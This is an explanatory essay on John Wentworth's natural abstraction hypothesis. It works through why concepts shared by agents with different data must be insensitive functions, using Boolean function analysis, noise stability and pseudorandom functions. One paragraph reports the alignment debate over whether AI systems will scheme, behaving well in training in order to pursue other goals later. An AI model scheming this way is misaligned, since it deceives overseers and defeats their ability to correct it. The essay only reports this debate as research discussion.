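# Natural abstractions as features insensitive to details: why agents with different data can share only robust concepts

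## The argument and the ideas it rests on

People divide the world into things such as apples, trees and water bottles, and they mostly agree about which things are which. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people want, don't yet know whether an AI system that learns from the same world will divide it the same way. John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, thinks it largely will. His natural abstraction hypothesis is that certain concepts, called natural abstractions, are useful to almost anything that has to predict and act in the physical world, so a wide variety of agents (people, animals, AI systems) would arrive at roughly the same ones.

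An abstraction, in this usage, is a summary that throws away most of the detail of a thing and keeps what is useful for prediction. In AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, an interview on Daniel Filan's podcast about AI safety research, Wentworth used the water bottle on the table as an example. It contains something like a mole of particles, on the order of 10²³, yet six numbers are enough to describe where it is and which way it points. (Filan pointed out that one would also want to know whether the lid was open.)

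The hypothesis matters for AI because people's wishes are mostly about things at this level. Wentworth told Filan that he cares about trees and windows, and not much about fluctuations in quantum fields. An instruction to protect the trees works only if the system has some internal counterpart of "tree". If natural abstractions exist, anyone describing human values to a machine can ignore nearly all the functions of particles and fields that those values might conceivably have been. With good enough tools, researchers could also hope to find familiar concepts inside a neural network. If the machine's concepts differ from ours, the instruction may end up referring to something that resembles a tree only in the usual cases. *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* (2026) gives the example of standard image classifiers, which label photographs of apples much as people do but can report a toaster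 with high confidence when a little carefully chosen noise, barely noticeable to a person, is added.

Wentworth's hypothesis has several parts, and they could fail separately. In the interview he listed three: many kinds of mind converge on similar abstractions, these are mostly the ones humans already use, and they consist of information that remains relevant far from its source. In *Natural Abstractions*, a review of Wentworth's research programme, Chan, Lang and Jenner (2023) separated the claim that many cognitive systems learn similar abstractions from any particular mathematical account of them. They also noted that convergence does not require every agent to use the same abstractions. One agent may track a gear's speed and another its temperature, while neither tracks the thermal motion of a particular atom in the metal.

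The argument about insensitive functions is on the mathematical side of that division. It is an attempt to identify which concepts different agents could share, and it leaves open whether real minds learn them.

### Functions, bits and information

Wentworth treats a feature of the world as a function in order to reason about concepts mathematically. A digital photograph, for example, is a string of bits, each 0 or 1. A rule for answering "is there an apple in this picture?" takes that string as input and returns 1 for yes or 0 for no. The rule is a function f: {0,1}ⁿ → {0,1}, where n is the number of input bits.

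With n binary inputs there are 2ⁿ possible strings, and a function can assign either answer to each, so there are 2^(2ⁿ) such functions. Three inputs allow 256. In the AXRP interview, Wentworth takes an image to be roughly a million bits, which gives 2^(2^1,000,000) functions. A learner that favoured none of these functions in advance would need about 2^1,000,000 labelled images to identify the right one, because each label supplies at most one bit. Small children learn what "apple" means from one or two examples. They must therefore start out heavily biased towards a tiny share of the possible functions, and Wentworth wants to know which ones.

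An agent who sees only some of the input bits has to work with probabilities. A probability is a number from 0 to 1 that measures how likely an outcome is. For example, a fair coin has probability 1/2 of landing heads. Entropy measures how uncertain an agent is about which outcome will occur. Its formula is H = −Σ p log₂ p, where the sum runs over the possible outcomes and p is the probability of each. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, a coin that lands heads nine times in ten has about 0.47 bits, and a coin with two heads has 0 bits.

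Mutual information is the average amount by which learning one variable reduces uncertainty about another: I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X), where H(Y|X) is the entropy that remains in Y once X is known. If Y is an exact copy of a fair coin flip X, the mutual information is 1 bit. If the copy is wrong one time in ten, it falls to about 0.53 bits, and if Y is a separate coin flip, it is zero.

A combination of variables can also carry information that no single one of them carries. *Maybe Insensitive Functions are a Natural Ontology Generator?* (Wentworth, 2025) gives the example of someone who flips two coins in secret and then reveals that they landed the same way. The listener has gained one bit of information about the pair but still doesn't know how either coin landed.

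Parity, which computer scientists also call XOR, extends this to any number of inputs. It outputs 1 when the number of 1s among the inputs is odd and 0 when it is even. Majority outputs whichever value more than half of the inputs have. A single-input function, which mathematicians call a dictator, copies one chosen input. The table compares the three functions on the string 10110, and then on a long string of fair coin flips when an observer is missing a tenth of the flips.

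| Function | Output on 10110 | Effect of flipping one input | Correct guesses with a tenth of the inputs missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | 1 (three 1s, an odd number) | Always changes the output | 50% |
| Majority | 1 (three against two) | Changes the output only when the vote is as close as it can be | About 90% |
| Single-input (third input) | 1 | Changes the output only if it is the third input | 95% |

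For parity, an observer missing even one fair coin can do no better than guess at random, because that coin determines whether the total is odd or even. For majority, the missing tenth of the inputs can change the visible result only when the visible vote is fairly close, which it usually isn't. For a function that depends on a single input, the observer sees that input nine times in ten and otherwise has to guess at random.

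A function is insensitive, as the term is used here, if an agent can usually guess its output when some of the inputs are missing or wrong. Parity is the most sensitive function possible. A function that depends on only one input is even less sensitive than majority, which is a small problem for the argument because hardly anyone would want a word for the value of one particular pixel.

### The argument in six steps

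Spelled out, Wentworth's reasoning goes as follows.

1. Different agents have different data. This is an empirical claim and a safe one: two people looking at one apple stand in different places, and a person and a camera differ more than that.
2. To share a feature, agents must usually agree on its value. This is a conceptual claim about what sharing a feature amounts to.
3. If a feature is a sensitive function of the data, an agent who lacks a few of the inputs can do little better than guess its value. This is true by definition, and for parity with fair, independent inputs it is a short theorem.
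4. So a feature that agents share must be insensitive. This follows from the steps above it, given an assumption about which inputs the agents lack.
5. Almost all functions of many inputs are sensitive. This is a theorem, with a counting proof: for nearly every function of a million bits, someone who knows all but 50 of them has almost no information about the output.
6. So the few insensitive functions deserve study as candidates for natural abstractions. This is a conceptual judgement about where to look, and nobody has proved it.

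The demand for agreement is plausible for the ordinary vocabulary that agents use to describe what is in front of them, but it is too strong if applied to everything they can define. Two people can understand what it would mean for a beach to have an odd number of grains of sand, although neither will ever know whether it does. They share the definition but could agree on the value only by luck. The natural reply is that such concepts depend on others ("grain", "odd"), which people can apply and which they learned by applying. *Three Kinds Of Ontological Foundations* (Wentworth, 2025) holds that for language to work at all, most words must point to internal representations that approximately match between the people talking. Because this claim covers only most words, it allows exceptions such as the odd number of grains.

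Sensitivity prevents agents from agreeing on a feature only when the feature is sensitive to inputs that at least one of them lacks or has wrong. Two computers with exact copies of a file will always agree on its parity, which is why engineers use parity checks to find out whether a copy has changed. Similarly, everyone in a room can work out whether three coins on a table show an odd or even number of heads. To conclude that shared concepts must be insensitive in general, one has to assume that the gaps could fall almost anywhere in the data, so that a feature that depends delicately on any large part of it will eventually cause disagreement. This assumption seems fair for agents with different eyes or sensors, but less obviously fair for two AI systems given identical files.

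The counting theorem shows that insensitive functions are rare, so requiring shared features to be insensitive rules out nearly all functions. The requirement itself doesn't depend on the theorem. Shared features would have to be insensitive even if insensitive functions were common, though the requirement would then rule out very little. The theorem also treats every possible function as equally likely, and neither nature nor language picks out features that way, so it doesn't show that most of the features people have reason to care about are sensitive.

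In the last step, insensitivity is at best a necessary condition for a useful concept. A function that always outputs 0 gives the same result however much data is lost, but it is useless as a concept. Wentworth proposes searching for concepts among insensitive functions, and a further criterion is needed to distinguish "apple" from the constant function and the lone pixel.

### Where the argument comes from

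Philosophers had the underlying idea well before this. In a 1981 essay, *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination*, the philosopher of biology William Wimsatt argued that the mark of a real thing is that several independent means of access all detect it, which he called robustness. A tabletop that one can see, touch and measure is robust, whereas a speck that shows up only through one microscope may be a flaw in the lens. Wimsatt stressed that the methods must be truly independent, because two methods with the same flaw will agree because of that flaw. Wentworth argues similarly but draws a more modest conclusion, about what agents can share rather than what is real.

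Wentworth made the argument in 2023, in a few sentences explaining why he was offering a $500 prize for solving a mathematical problem. In the problem, a speaker teaches a word to a listener who sees only part of each scene, and the task is to find the mix of functions that lets the most information through. Wentworth expected natural abstractions to be insensitive features of the world because agents do not all have the same input data. He gave parity as an example of a sensitive function and majority as an example of an insensitive one, and referred readers to an earlier argument that the vast majority of functions are sensitive.

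Wentworth returned to the subject on 10 November 2025 in *Three Kinds Of Ontological Foundations*, where he asked why a water bottle seems a natural thing to single out but its left half does not. An agent's ontology is the set of kinds of things in its picture of the world. Wentworth grouped the possible explanations for preferring one ontology to another by whether they rest on guarantees that one agent's concepts will translate into another's (as his later theory of natural latents does), on the structure of the environment, or on the structure of minds.

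Two weeks later, on 24 November, *Maybe Insensitive Functions are a Natural Ontology Generator?* proposed insensitivity as a possible source of natural ontologies in its own right. The reasoning had shifted slightly since 2023, because the prize problem needed two parties with different views of a scene and the later post needs only one agent. In practice, an agent won't know every input to a function that has a great many of them, and if the function is sensitive, those few unknown inputs leave the agent able to say almost nothing about the output. Wentworth's leading example is a gas, which even a superintelligence could measure only with limited precision. On this argument, a sensitive feature is useless to each agent individually, even if they never try to share it.

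The post does not formally define "insensitive". One reader pointed this out in the comments and suggested understanding the word in terms of symmetry, as a property that stays the same when the data change in certain ways. Another objected with an example involving parity. Suppose the laws of physics turned over coins in a long row at random, but always an even number at a time. The parity of the number of heads would be conserved, as energy is, yet an observer who missed a single coin would have no idea what the parity was. The exchange ended without agreement.

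The objection seems right if the aim is to explain how agents with incomplete data come to agree, since a value's constancy over time does not help an observer who cannot work out the value. But the working definition does not specify how many inputs may be missing, whether they are missing at random, or how often the guess has to be correct. Wentworth ended the post by asking for a fuller characterisation that could be used to determine quantitatively which quantities in an arbitrary function are sensitive, insensitive, or somewhere in between.

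## Why a few unknown inputs make most functions unpredictable

Wentworth's *Maybe Insensitive Functions are a Natural Ontology Generator?* sketches a short proof that almost all functions are sensitive. The first step is to choose a function at random by flipping a fair coin for each possible string of n bits and recording the result as the function's output on that string. The results form a table with 2ⁿ rows. Every table is equally likely, so anything that is almost certain to be true of a random table is true of almost all functions.

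Suppose an observer has the whole table but sees only n − k bits of the input string, whose bits also came from fair coin flips. The k missing bits can take 2ᵏ combinations of values, so 2ᵏ rows of the table fit what the observer sees. With three bits missing, there are eight such rows. If six of them have the output 1, the observer should give the output 1 a probability of 6/8, which is the best prediction possible with the information they have.

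However, those rows were filled in by coin flips, so if there are many of them, close to half will be 1s. With k missing bits, the fraction of 1s has an average of 1/2 and a standard deviation (its typical distance from the average) of ½·2^(−k/2). For ten missing bits, there are 1,024 rows and the standard deviation is 1/64, or about 1.6 percentage points.

The entropy formula converts this into information. Before seeing anything, the observer has almost exactly 1 bit of uncertainty about the output. If the fraction of 1s among the remaining rows is ½ + δ, the uncertainty that remains is

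H(½ + δ) ≈ 1 − (2/ln 2)·δ².

There is no term in δ alone because entropy has its peak at ½ and is flat there, so a small imbalance in the rows tells the observer very little. The average of δ² is the square of the standard deviation, ¼·2^(−k), and the observer's information about the output is therefore

I ≈ (2/ln 2)·¼·2^(−k) ≈ 0.72·2^(−k) bits.

Each additional missing input halves it. The total number of inputs, n, does not appear in the formula. Someone who sees 999,950 bits out of a million can predict the output no better than someone who sees 10 bits out of 60, since both are missing 50.

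Fractions of a bit are hard to interpret, and the argument about shared concepts is about agreement. We can therefore compare the first agent with a second one that sees the entire string and knows the output. The first agent guesses the more common output among the remaining rows and is right with probability ½ + |δ|. The average size of a deviation on a bell curve is about 0.8 standard deviations, so the two agents agree with probability of about ½ + 0.4·2^(−k/2).

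| Missing inputs | Rows that remain | Information about the output | Chance of agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.5 bits | 75% |
| 5 | 32 | 0.023 bits | 57% |
| 10 | 1,024 | 0.0007 bits | 51.2% |
| 20 | About a million | 7 × 10⁻⁷ bits | 50.04% |
| 50 | About 10¹⁵ | 6 × 10⁻¹⁶ bits | 50.000001% |

The first two rows are exact calculations, because the approximations are poor when so few rows remain. In Wentworth's case of 50 unknown bits in a million, the first agent would guess correctly about one more time in 84 million than someone tossing a coin.

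A bit counts as missing here only if nothing else the observer sees helps with guessing it. A pixel in a photograph usually resembles its neighbours, so an observer who loses one pixel loses much less information than the pixel contains. Fifty bits that are missing in this sense might correspond to a fair-sized patch of the picture.

### Could an observer get lucky?

The figures in the table are averages, so an observer can do much better in some cases. Reshef and Vadhan (2010) worked out when this happens. Their paper, *On Extractors and Exposure-Resilient Functions for Sublogarithmic Entropy*, studies functions whose output stays hidden from an adversary who has read most of the input, a property useful in cryptography. They proved that a random function almost certainly has this property for every choice of k missing inputs, even if k is a small constant, provided one averages over the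 values of the bits the adversary can see.

If the output has to stay hidden for every combination of visible values, k must instead exceed roughly log₂ n, which is about 20 for a million inputs. With ten inputs missing, each combination of visible values leaves 1,024 possible rows, and the chance that a particular set of these rows contains only 1s is 2^(−1,024). But each choice of missing inputs gives 2^(999,990) such sets, so many of them do contain only 1s, and an observer who sees the matching values knows the output for certain. With 20 inputs missing, each set has over a million rows, and there are too few sets for any of them to be likely to contain only 1s. Fifty missing inputs is well above the threshold, and by a similar calculation, even the luckiest observer would be right only about 50.002% of the time.

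A typical function is not quite as sensitive to missing inputs as parity. With one bit missing, an observer can never guess parity better than chance, but can still guess a random function's output correctly three times in four. After a dozen or so missing inputs, the difference hardly matters.

### Most functions are ones nobody could use

The mathematics is correct, but giving every table the same weight is a strange way to count potential concepts. Most functions with a million inputs can't be specified much more briefly than by listing all 2^1,000,000 outputs. In *Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?*, Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick (2016) estimated that describing a generic function of more than 260 inputs takes more bits than there are atoms in the universe. They also argued that the functions people want in practice need far fewer parameters, often exponentially fewer. *DNNs, Dataset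 Statistics, and Correlation Functions* (2025) discusses their estimate and adds that the more interesting problem is how a network finds the functions that work, such as one that recognises dogs from pixels.

A generic function is as impractical to compute as it is to write down. Claude Shannon proved that almost all functions of n bits need circuits, or networks of simple gates such as AND, OR and NOT, with around 2ⁿ/n gates. *Quantum Analog of Shannon's Lower Bound Theorem* (Basu and Parida, 2023) extends the lower bound to quantum circuits, so quantum computers could not compute these functions efficiently either. In both Shannon's theorem and Wentworth's, "almost all" means that the exceptions are a vanishing share of the 2^(2ⁿ) tables. Every concept that any agent has ever used is among Shannon's exceptions, and it would not be very surprising if many were among Wentworth's too.

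There is direct evidence that real categories are unlike random tables. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that prints it. At most one string in a million has a program 21 or more bits shorter than the string itself. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) applies this measure to real data, using trained neural networks to compress the labels of two standard collections of small photographs. Even counting the size of the network, the compressed file was far shorter than a plain list of the labels, which rules out, with extremely high confidence, that the labels were drawn uniformly at random.

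In *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (2023), Mingard, Rees and colleagues tested a learner that treats all functions of seven bits as equally likely. These functions have 128 possible inputs. They gave the learner the correct outputs for 64 of them, and it chose at random among the roughly 2 × 10¹⁹ functions that fit. On the other 64 inputs, it did no better than chance. Real neural networks favour simple functions, which is one reason they can learn.

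AI alignment researchers have had a similar dispute about whether advanced AI systems will scheme, meaning that they will behave well in training only as a way to pursue other goals later. Some argue that they probably will, because more of the possible systems are schemers than not. *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* replies that similar reasoning would predict that neural networks fail on new data, since far more of the functions that fit the training examples get new data wrong than get it right. Networks often do well on new data, so counting functions is a poor guide to what training produces.

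This objection matters less for Wentworth's argument, because the requirement that shared features be insensitive does not depend on how many functions are sensitive. But it does weaken the impression that the requirement rules out a lot. If no agent could have represented most of the excluded functions anyway, the requirement may eliminate very few real candidates.

One family of simple functions does pass it: those computed by circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates with a fixed number of layers, in which a gate can take any number of inputs and the number of gates grows no faster than some fixed power of n. Linial, Mansour and Nisan proved that all such functions have low average sensitivity, meaning that for a typical string only a small share of the inputs would change the output if flipped alone. *A Counterexample to the Generalized Linial-Nisan Conjecture* (2011) starts from this result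 to study what happens when several bits flip together, and *Sensitivity Lower Bounds via Locally Testable Codes* (2026) relies on later bounds of this kind by Boppana and Rossman. If a simple rule is one built from a few layers of "and", "or" and "not", then most simple rules with many inputs are insensitive to most of them, and the uniform count suggests the opposite.

### Short rules with unpredictable outputs

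But simplicity does not guarantee insensitivity. Parity is a counterexample, since a one-line program can compute it by going through the bits and switching the answer at each 1. Cryptography provides many more examples.

A pseudorandom function is a short program with a secret key, built so that its outputs look random to anyone without the key. *Pseudorandom Functions in NC1 from LWE/LPN/CDH* (Ding, Jain and Komargodski, 2026) defines this with a test in which someone picks a key at random and lets a tester submit inputs and see the outputs. The tester can use earlier outputs to choose later inputs. The function is pseudorandom if no efficient tester has more than a negligible advantage in distinguishing it from a table filled in by coin flips.

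Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali found the classic way to build a pseudorandom function. Their construction uses a generator, a program that turns a short random seed into a string twice as long that still looks random. The key is the first seed. The function reads its input one bit at a time. For each bit, it runs the generator on the current seed and keeps half of the output as the next seed, the left half for a 0 and the right half for a 1. The seed after the last bit is the function's output. An observer who doesn't know one of the input bits doesn't know which half to keep at that step, and the two choices lead to seeds that look unrelated.

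Even an agent who knows a pseudorandom function's key, and could compute the output at once from the full input, can predict it almost no better than chance once a moderate number of input bits are hidden. Suppose that, with k bits hidden, the possible outputs were noticeably more lopsided than those of a random table. A tester could then pick a string, vary those k bits, and tally the outputs. The lopsided tally would distinguish the function from a random one, contradicting the definition of a pseudorandom function.

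Fan, Li and Yang (2021) proved in *The Exact Complexity of Pseudorandom Functions and the Black-Box Natural Proof Barrier* that if pseudorandom functions exist, small circuits can compute some of them, using only about two gates per input. They also proved that no circuit can compute one with appreciably fewer. Parity takes about one gate per input if the gates can compute the parity of two bits, so a function that looks random may need only about twice as many gates as parity.

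The security of these constructions rests on assumptions that certain problems are hard. The general assumption is that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Ding and colleagues used more specific assumptions to build pseudorandom functions from circuits whose number of layers grows only with the logarithm of the input length. One of these assumptions concerns learning parity from noisy data. A learner receives many random strings, each with the parity of the bits in the same secret set of positions. Linear algebra quickly reveals the set if every parity is correct, but cryptographers believe that no efficient method can find it if a fraction of them are wrong.

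Pseudorandom functions would make terrible words even if no inputs were missing, because no efficient learner could work out the rule from examples. This limits how much they support Wentworth's argument, since an agent might ignore such functions because they are unlearnable rather than because they are sensitive to their inputs. Parity over a known set of coins is a better example, because people can learn and use the rule but cannot apply it when one coin is hidden.

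How common sensitivity is among simple rules depends on what counts as simple. Rules made from a few layers of AND and OR are guaranteed to have low sensitivity. That guarantee disappears if parity is also allowed as a basic operation, and Ding and colleagues mention a recent candidate for a pseudorandom function built from a fixed number of layers of AND, OR and parity gates. There is no neutral way to draw a short program at random, so we can't calculate what share of the features an agent might reasonably consider would stay predictable with a few inputs missing. In physics, simple laws can produce sensitive predictions through chaos.

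The uniform count still shows that most functions are not robust, and the cryptographic examples suggest that a short description is not enough to make a function robust. When two people with different views of a table agree that there is an apple on it, something must make their rule for "apple" give the same answer despite the differences in what they see. The rule may depend on a great many pixels, with no single pixel determining the answer.

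## Measuring how much a function depends on missing or wrong inputs

Mathematicians have several ways to measure insensitivity, though the forum posts on insensitive functions don't give any. These methods come from the analysis of Boolean functions, which turn a string of bits into a single bit. O'Donnell's textbook *Analysis of Boolean Functions* (2014) explains many of them through elections. The inputs are votes for one of two candidates, the function is the voting rule, and the problem is to find how often lost or misrecorded votes change the result.

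In the measures below, the inputs are independent fair coin flips and, except where stated, the function is balanced, meaning it outputs 1 on exactly half of all input strings. Without the balance condition, constant and nearly constant functions would score best.

### Flipping one input

The influence of an input is the probability that flipping only that input changes the output. In a majority vote with a million and one voters, one voter can change the result only if the others are tied, which happens about 0.08% of the time. The total influence is the sum of all the inputs' influences, which equals the average number of inputs that could each change the output on their own.

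A function that depends on only one of its n inputs has a total influence of 1, because flipping that input always changes the output. Parity has a total influence of n. Majority has about √(2n/π) when n is large, or roughly 800 for a million inputs. A random function has about n/2, because each flip leads to a row of the truth table whose output was chosen independently at random.

No balanced function has a total influence below 1, and only functions that copy or negate a single input reach that minimum. O'Donnell shows that no monotone function (one whose output never goes from 1 to 0 when an input goes from 0 to 1) has a higher total influence than majority. By this measure, majority is a poor model of an insensitive function, which is one reason to look at what happens when many inputs are missing or wrong at once.

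### Losing many inputs, or getting them wrong

For these measures it helps to write each 0 as +1 and each 1 as −1, for outputs as well as inputs.

Suppose an observer sees each input with probability p. Given what they see, the output has some average value between −1 and +1. An average of +1 or −1 means that they know the answer, and 0 means that they have no idea. Kamath, Kumar and Manurangsi, in *When Majority Fails*, study the typical size of this average with the sign ignored:

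Φ_p(f) = E|E[f(x) | the inputs seen]|.

The inner E averages over the values of the missing inputs, and the outer E averages over what the observer sees. The observer's best guess is right with probability ½ + ½Φ_p(f).

To model wrong inputs, we use a second copy of the string in which each input keeps its original value with probability ρ and is otherwise replaced by a new coin flip. The new flip is right half the time, so at ρ = 0.8 one input in ten is wrong on average. The noise stability of f is the average of f(x)·f(y), where x is the original and y is the copy. This equals the probability that the two outputs agree minus the probability that they disagree, so a stability of 0.8 means they agree 90% of the time.

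### Splitting a function into parities

Both measures become easy to calculate once the function is written as a sum of simpler pieces. With +1 and −1 as the values, multiplying several inputs together gives their parity, because the product is −1 exactly when an odd number of them are −1. Every function of n bits is a sum of such products with fixed coefficients, and there is only one way to write it. This sum is the function's Fourier expansion. O'Donnell (2012), in lecture notes also called *Analysis of Boolean Functions*, gives the majority of three inputs as an example:

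majority = ½x₁ + ½x₂ + ½x₃ − ½x₁x₂x₃.

If the inputs are +1, +1 and −1, this comes to ½ + ½ − ½ + ½ = 1, which is the correct output. The number of inputs in a term is its degree, and the square of its coefficient is its weight. The weights of a function with outputs ±1 add up to 1. In this function, the three terms of degree 1 have a weight of ¼ each, or ¾ together, and the term of degree 3 has the other ¼.

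Now add noise. An input and its noisy copy have an average product of ρ: with probability ρ the copy is faithful and the product is 1, and otherwise the product is as likely to be −1 as +1. The inputs are independent, so for a term with d inputs these averages multiply to give ρ^d. Products of two different terms average to zero. The noise stability is therefore the sum of the weights, each multiplied by ρ^d:

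- single-input function: ρ = 0.8
- majority of three: ¾ρ + ¼ρ³ = 0.6 + 0.128 = 0.728
- parity of three: ρ³ = 0.512

At ρ = 0.8, then, the output survives noise 90% of the time for the single-input function, 86.4% for majority and 75.6% for parity.

Missing inputs have a similar effect, because an observer can evaluate a term only if they see all d of its inputs, which has probability p^d. For majority at p = 0.8, the observer sees all three inputs with probability 0.512 and knows the output. They see exactly two with probability 0.384, and half the time these agree and determine the output. They see only one with probability 0.096, and the average output then has size ½ and the same sign as that input. Φ is therefore 0.512 + 0.192 + 0.048 = 0.752. For the other two functions, Φ equals the noise stability, 0.8 and 0.512.

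In general, the mean square of the observer's average output is exactly the noise stability at ρ = p. Φ_p, which uses the absolute value instead of the square, lies between the noise stability and its square root. A function that is very stable under wrong inputs is therefore also very predictable when inputs are missing, and one with almost no stability is almost unpredictable.

A function that is insensitive in this sense has most of its weight on terms of low degree. At ρ = 0.8, a term with 20 inputs keeps only about 1% of its weight. A random function spreads its weight almost evenly over all 2ⁿ terms, most of which involve about half of the inputs, so even slight noise removes nearly all of it. This is another way to see the counting result about random functions. Total influence equals the average degree of the terms, with each term counted in proportion to its weight. For majority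 of three, that is ¾·1 + ¼·3 = 1.5.

### A function that tolerates one error but not many

A function can have low influence without having high stability. The usual example is Tribes, which divides the inputs into groups called tribes and outputs 1 if every input in at least one tribe is 1. The number of tribes is chosen to make the function as close to balanced as possible. With 16 inputs per tribe, this takes about 45,000 tribes, or about 727,000 inputs.

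A voter in Tribes matters only if the other 15 members of their tribe all vote 1 and no other tribe is unanimous, which is very rare. But when a tenth of the inputs are wrong, a tribe whose unanimous vote decided the outcome stays unanimous with probability 0.9¹⁶, or about 19%, and whether another tribe has become unanimous is mostly chance.

| Function of about 727,000 inputs | Total influence | Chance that the output survives when 10% of inputs are wrong |
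|---|---|---|
| Single-input | 1 | 90% |
| Tribes | About 11 | 57% |
| Majority | About 680 | 80% |
| Parity | About 727,000 | 50% |

Whether Tribes or majority is more stable depends on the amount of noise. If one input in a thousand is wrong, Tribes changes its output about 1.1% of the time and majority about 2%. If one in a hundred is wrong, the figures are about 10% and 6%. For any fixed amount of noise, the stability of Tribes falls towards zero as the number of inputs grows. The blog post *When did Majority become the stablest?* concludes that no single function seems to be most stable at every noise level. It also gives a less artificial function with similarly low influences, which checks whether random bits arranged in a circle contain a long enough unbroken run of 1s.

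Features that require many details to be right in one place are likely to have this problem. For example, "somewhere in this picture, 16 particular pixels match a template exactly" would be a poor basis for a shared word, even though hardly any single pixel affects it.

### Stable functions tend to have special inputs

Kahn, Kalai and Linial proved that every balanced function has at least one input whose influence is at least a constant times (log n)/n, so a balanced function can't spread its dependence so thinly that every input's influence is close to 1/n. *Interactions of Computational Complexity Theory and Mathematics* (2017) describes this as the impossibility of a perfectly fair vote. The tribes function comes within a constant factor of this lower bound. If a balanced function treats all its inputs alike, its total influence must therefore grow at least as fast as log n, and a balanced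 function with lower total influence must depend on some inputs more than others.

Friedgut's theorem, as stated in *Noise-Resistant Boolean-Functions are Juntas* (Kindler and Safra, 2004), says that a Boolean function with total influence below k agrees with one that depends on at most 9^(k/ε) inputs, except on a fraction ε of strings. This bound doesn't grow with the total number of inputs, but it can be enormous. With a total influence of 2 and a tolerance of 10%, it is 9²⁰, or about 10¹⁹. That is far more than the number of bits in a million-bit image, so the theorem rules out no function of such an image.

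Bourgain proved a similar result using the weight on high-degree terms. If the terms with more than k inputs have a total weight slightly below the order of 1/√k, the function is close to one that depends on at most k·10^k inputs. For majority, this weight is about 0.5/√k, which is slightly too large for the theorem to apply. So in the limit of small noise and many inputs, a function can be much more stable than majority only if it depends mostly on a limited set of inputs.

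A function that depends on a single pixel is therefore an extreme case of a general pattern, that the most stable functions depend on very few inputs. Concepts that use evidence from all over an image necessarily produce somewhat more disagreement. If single-input functions are excluded, which function maximises agreement depends on the kind of error.

### Are voting functions the least sensitive?

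In *Maybe Insensitive Functions are a Natural Ontology Generator?*, Wentworth recalls that, in a specific sense, the least sensitive binary functions are voting functions, where each input has a positive or negative weight and the output depends on whether the total is positive. The post doesn't give the theorem, but the closest match may be in Peres's *Noise Stability of Weighted Majority*. That paper shows that if each input is flipped with probability ε, the outcome of a weighted vote changes with probability at most 2√ε, whatever the weights and number of voters. *Noise Sensitivity of Boolean Functions and Applications to Percolation* had already shown that all weighted votes are stable, but with a weaker bound based on the fourth root of ε.

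The proof is short. Suppose each input has a 1% chance of being wrong, independently of the others. Dealing the inputs at random into 100 groups and flipping every input in one randomly chosen group produces the same noise. Each group acts as a single voter whose weight is the sum of its members' contributions, so the election has only 100 voters. O'Donnell shows that a weighted vote with m voters has a total influence of at most √m, which is 10 in this case. Flipping a randomly chosen group therefore changes the result at most 10% of the time. For simple majority, the true figure is about 6.4%. Peres's bound is looser than 10%, partly because it counts a tie as a third outcome.

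So weighted votes are all reasonably stable, but this doesn't make them the least sensitive functions. A single-input function, which is a vote with all its weight on one voter, changes only 1% of the time under the same noise. Some stable functions are not weighted votes. For example, the function that indicates whether two particular coins match is the parity of two inputs. It has a stability of 0.64 at ρ = 0.8, and no set of weights on the individual coins can express it.

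Wentworth's remark becomes nearly right if small combinations of inputs can vote too, with each ballot being the parity of up to k inputs. A family of functions is stable if small enough noise rarely changes its members' outputs, however many inputs they have. O'Donnell shows that each member of a stable family is close to an election of this kind, with the same k for the whole family. Conversely, for any fixed k, the family of all such elections is stable. Kane proved that the probability of a changed result is at most about √ε, apart from a factor that grows slowly as ε shrinks. These results describe insensitivity quite fully for yes-or-no functions of fair coin flips, but Wentworth had asked for a description that would also work for something like the future state of a gas.

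### How many functions survive

The simplest way to count insensitive functions uses a stricter measure, worst-case sensitivity, which is the largest number of inputs in any string that would each change the output if flipped alone. In *Smooth Boolean Functions are Easy*, Gopalan, Nisan and colleagues proved that if this number is s, the function's values on all strings within 2s flips of one starting string determine all its other values.

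To see why, take a string that is 2s + 1 flips away from the start. Undoing any one of those flips gives a neighbouring string one step closer to the start, so the string has 2s + 1 neighbours whose values are already known. At most s of them can have a different output from the string, so the output shared by the majority must be the string's own. The same argument then works for strings 2s + 2 flips away, and so on outwards.

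With n = 20 and s = 2, 1 + 20 + 190 + 1,140 + 4,845 = 6,196 strings lie within four flips of the start. At most 2^6,196 of the 2^1,048,576 functions have a worst-case sensitivity of 2 or less.

However, this test also rejects functions worth keeping. In the closest possible vote among a million and one people, any voter on the winning side could change the result, so majority has a worst-case sensitivity of about half a million. Its average sensitivity is only about 800. The functions that pass the test ignore most of the data. Gopalan and colleagues cite Simon's result that a function with worst-case sensitivity s depends on at most s·4^s inputs, which for s = 2 means 32 pixels out of a million. Huang proved in 2019 that such a function has no Fourier terms of degree above s², settling a conjecture that Gopalan and colleagues had described as open.

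Far more functions count as stable under the average-case measures. For example, there are about 2^84,700 ways to take majority on 20 inputs, with some rule for ties, and reverse its output on 1% of the 1,048,576 possible strings. Two observers applying the same altered function to noisy copies of a string would disagree at most two percentage points more often than with the original, so nearly all the stability remains. The altered functions are still a tiny share of all functions on 20 inputs, but because the exceptions can be arbitrary, most of the altered functions have no description much shorter than a list of their exceptions.

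Two agents could hold different near-copies of a function without noticing, because their answers would differ on at most 2% of strings. It therefore makes more sense to count groups of nearly identical functions. There are at most about 2^(n²) different weighted votes on n inputs, and about 2^(n^(k+1)) if the votes can also include parities of up to k inputs. Each function in a stable family is close to one of these, so even the average-case measures allow few such groups.

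### Average cases and worst cases

Wentworth's argument requires only that agents usually agree, which is an average-case condition. The worst-case condition is stronger than necessary and would exclude majority, but its guarantee applies to every string. Gopalan and colleagues show that after n/(10s) random flips to any string, the output is still the same with probability 0.9. With majority, a few flips can easily change the output if the string starts near a tie.

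An average-case guarantee also depends on which strings are common. Total influence is the average number of inputs that could each change the output by themselves. For the function that outputs 1 only if all 20 inputs are 1, it is about 0.00004 when the inputs are fair coin flips. If each input is instead independently 1 with probability 96.6%, the function outputs 1 about half the time and its total influence is about 10. Pixels in real images aren't independent fair coin flips, so a calculation that assumes they are doesn't measure how sensitive "apple" is to them.

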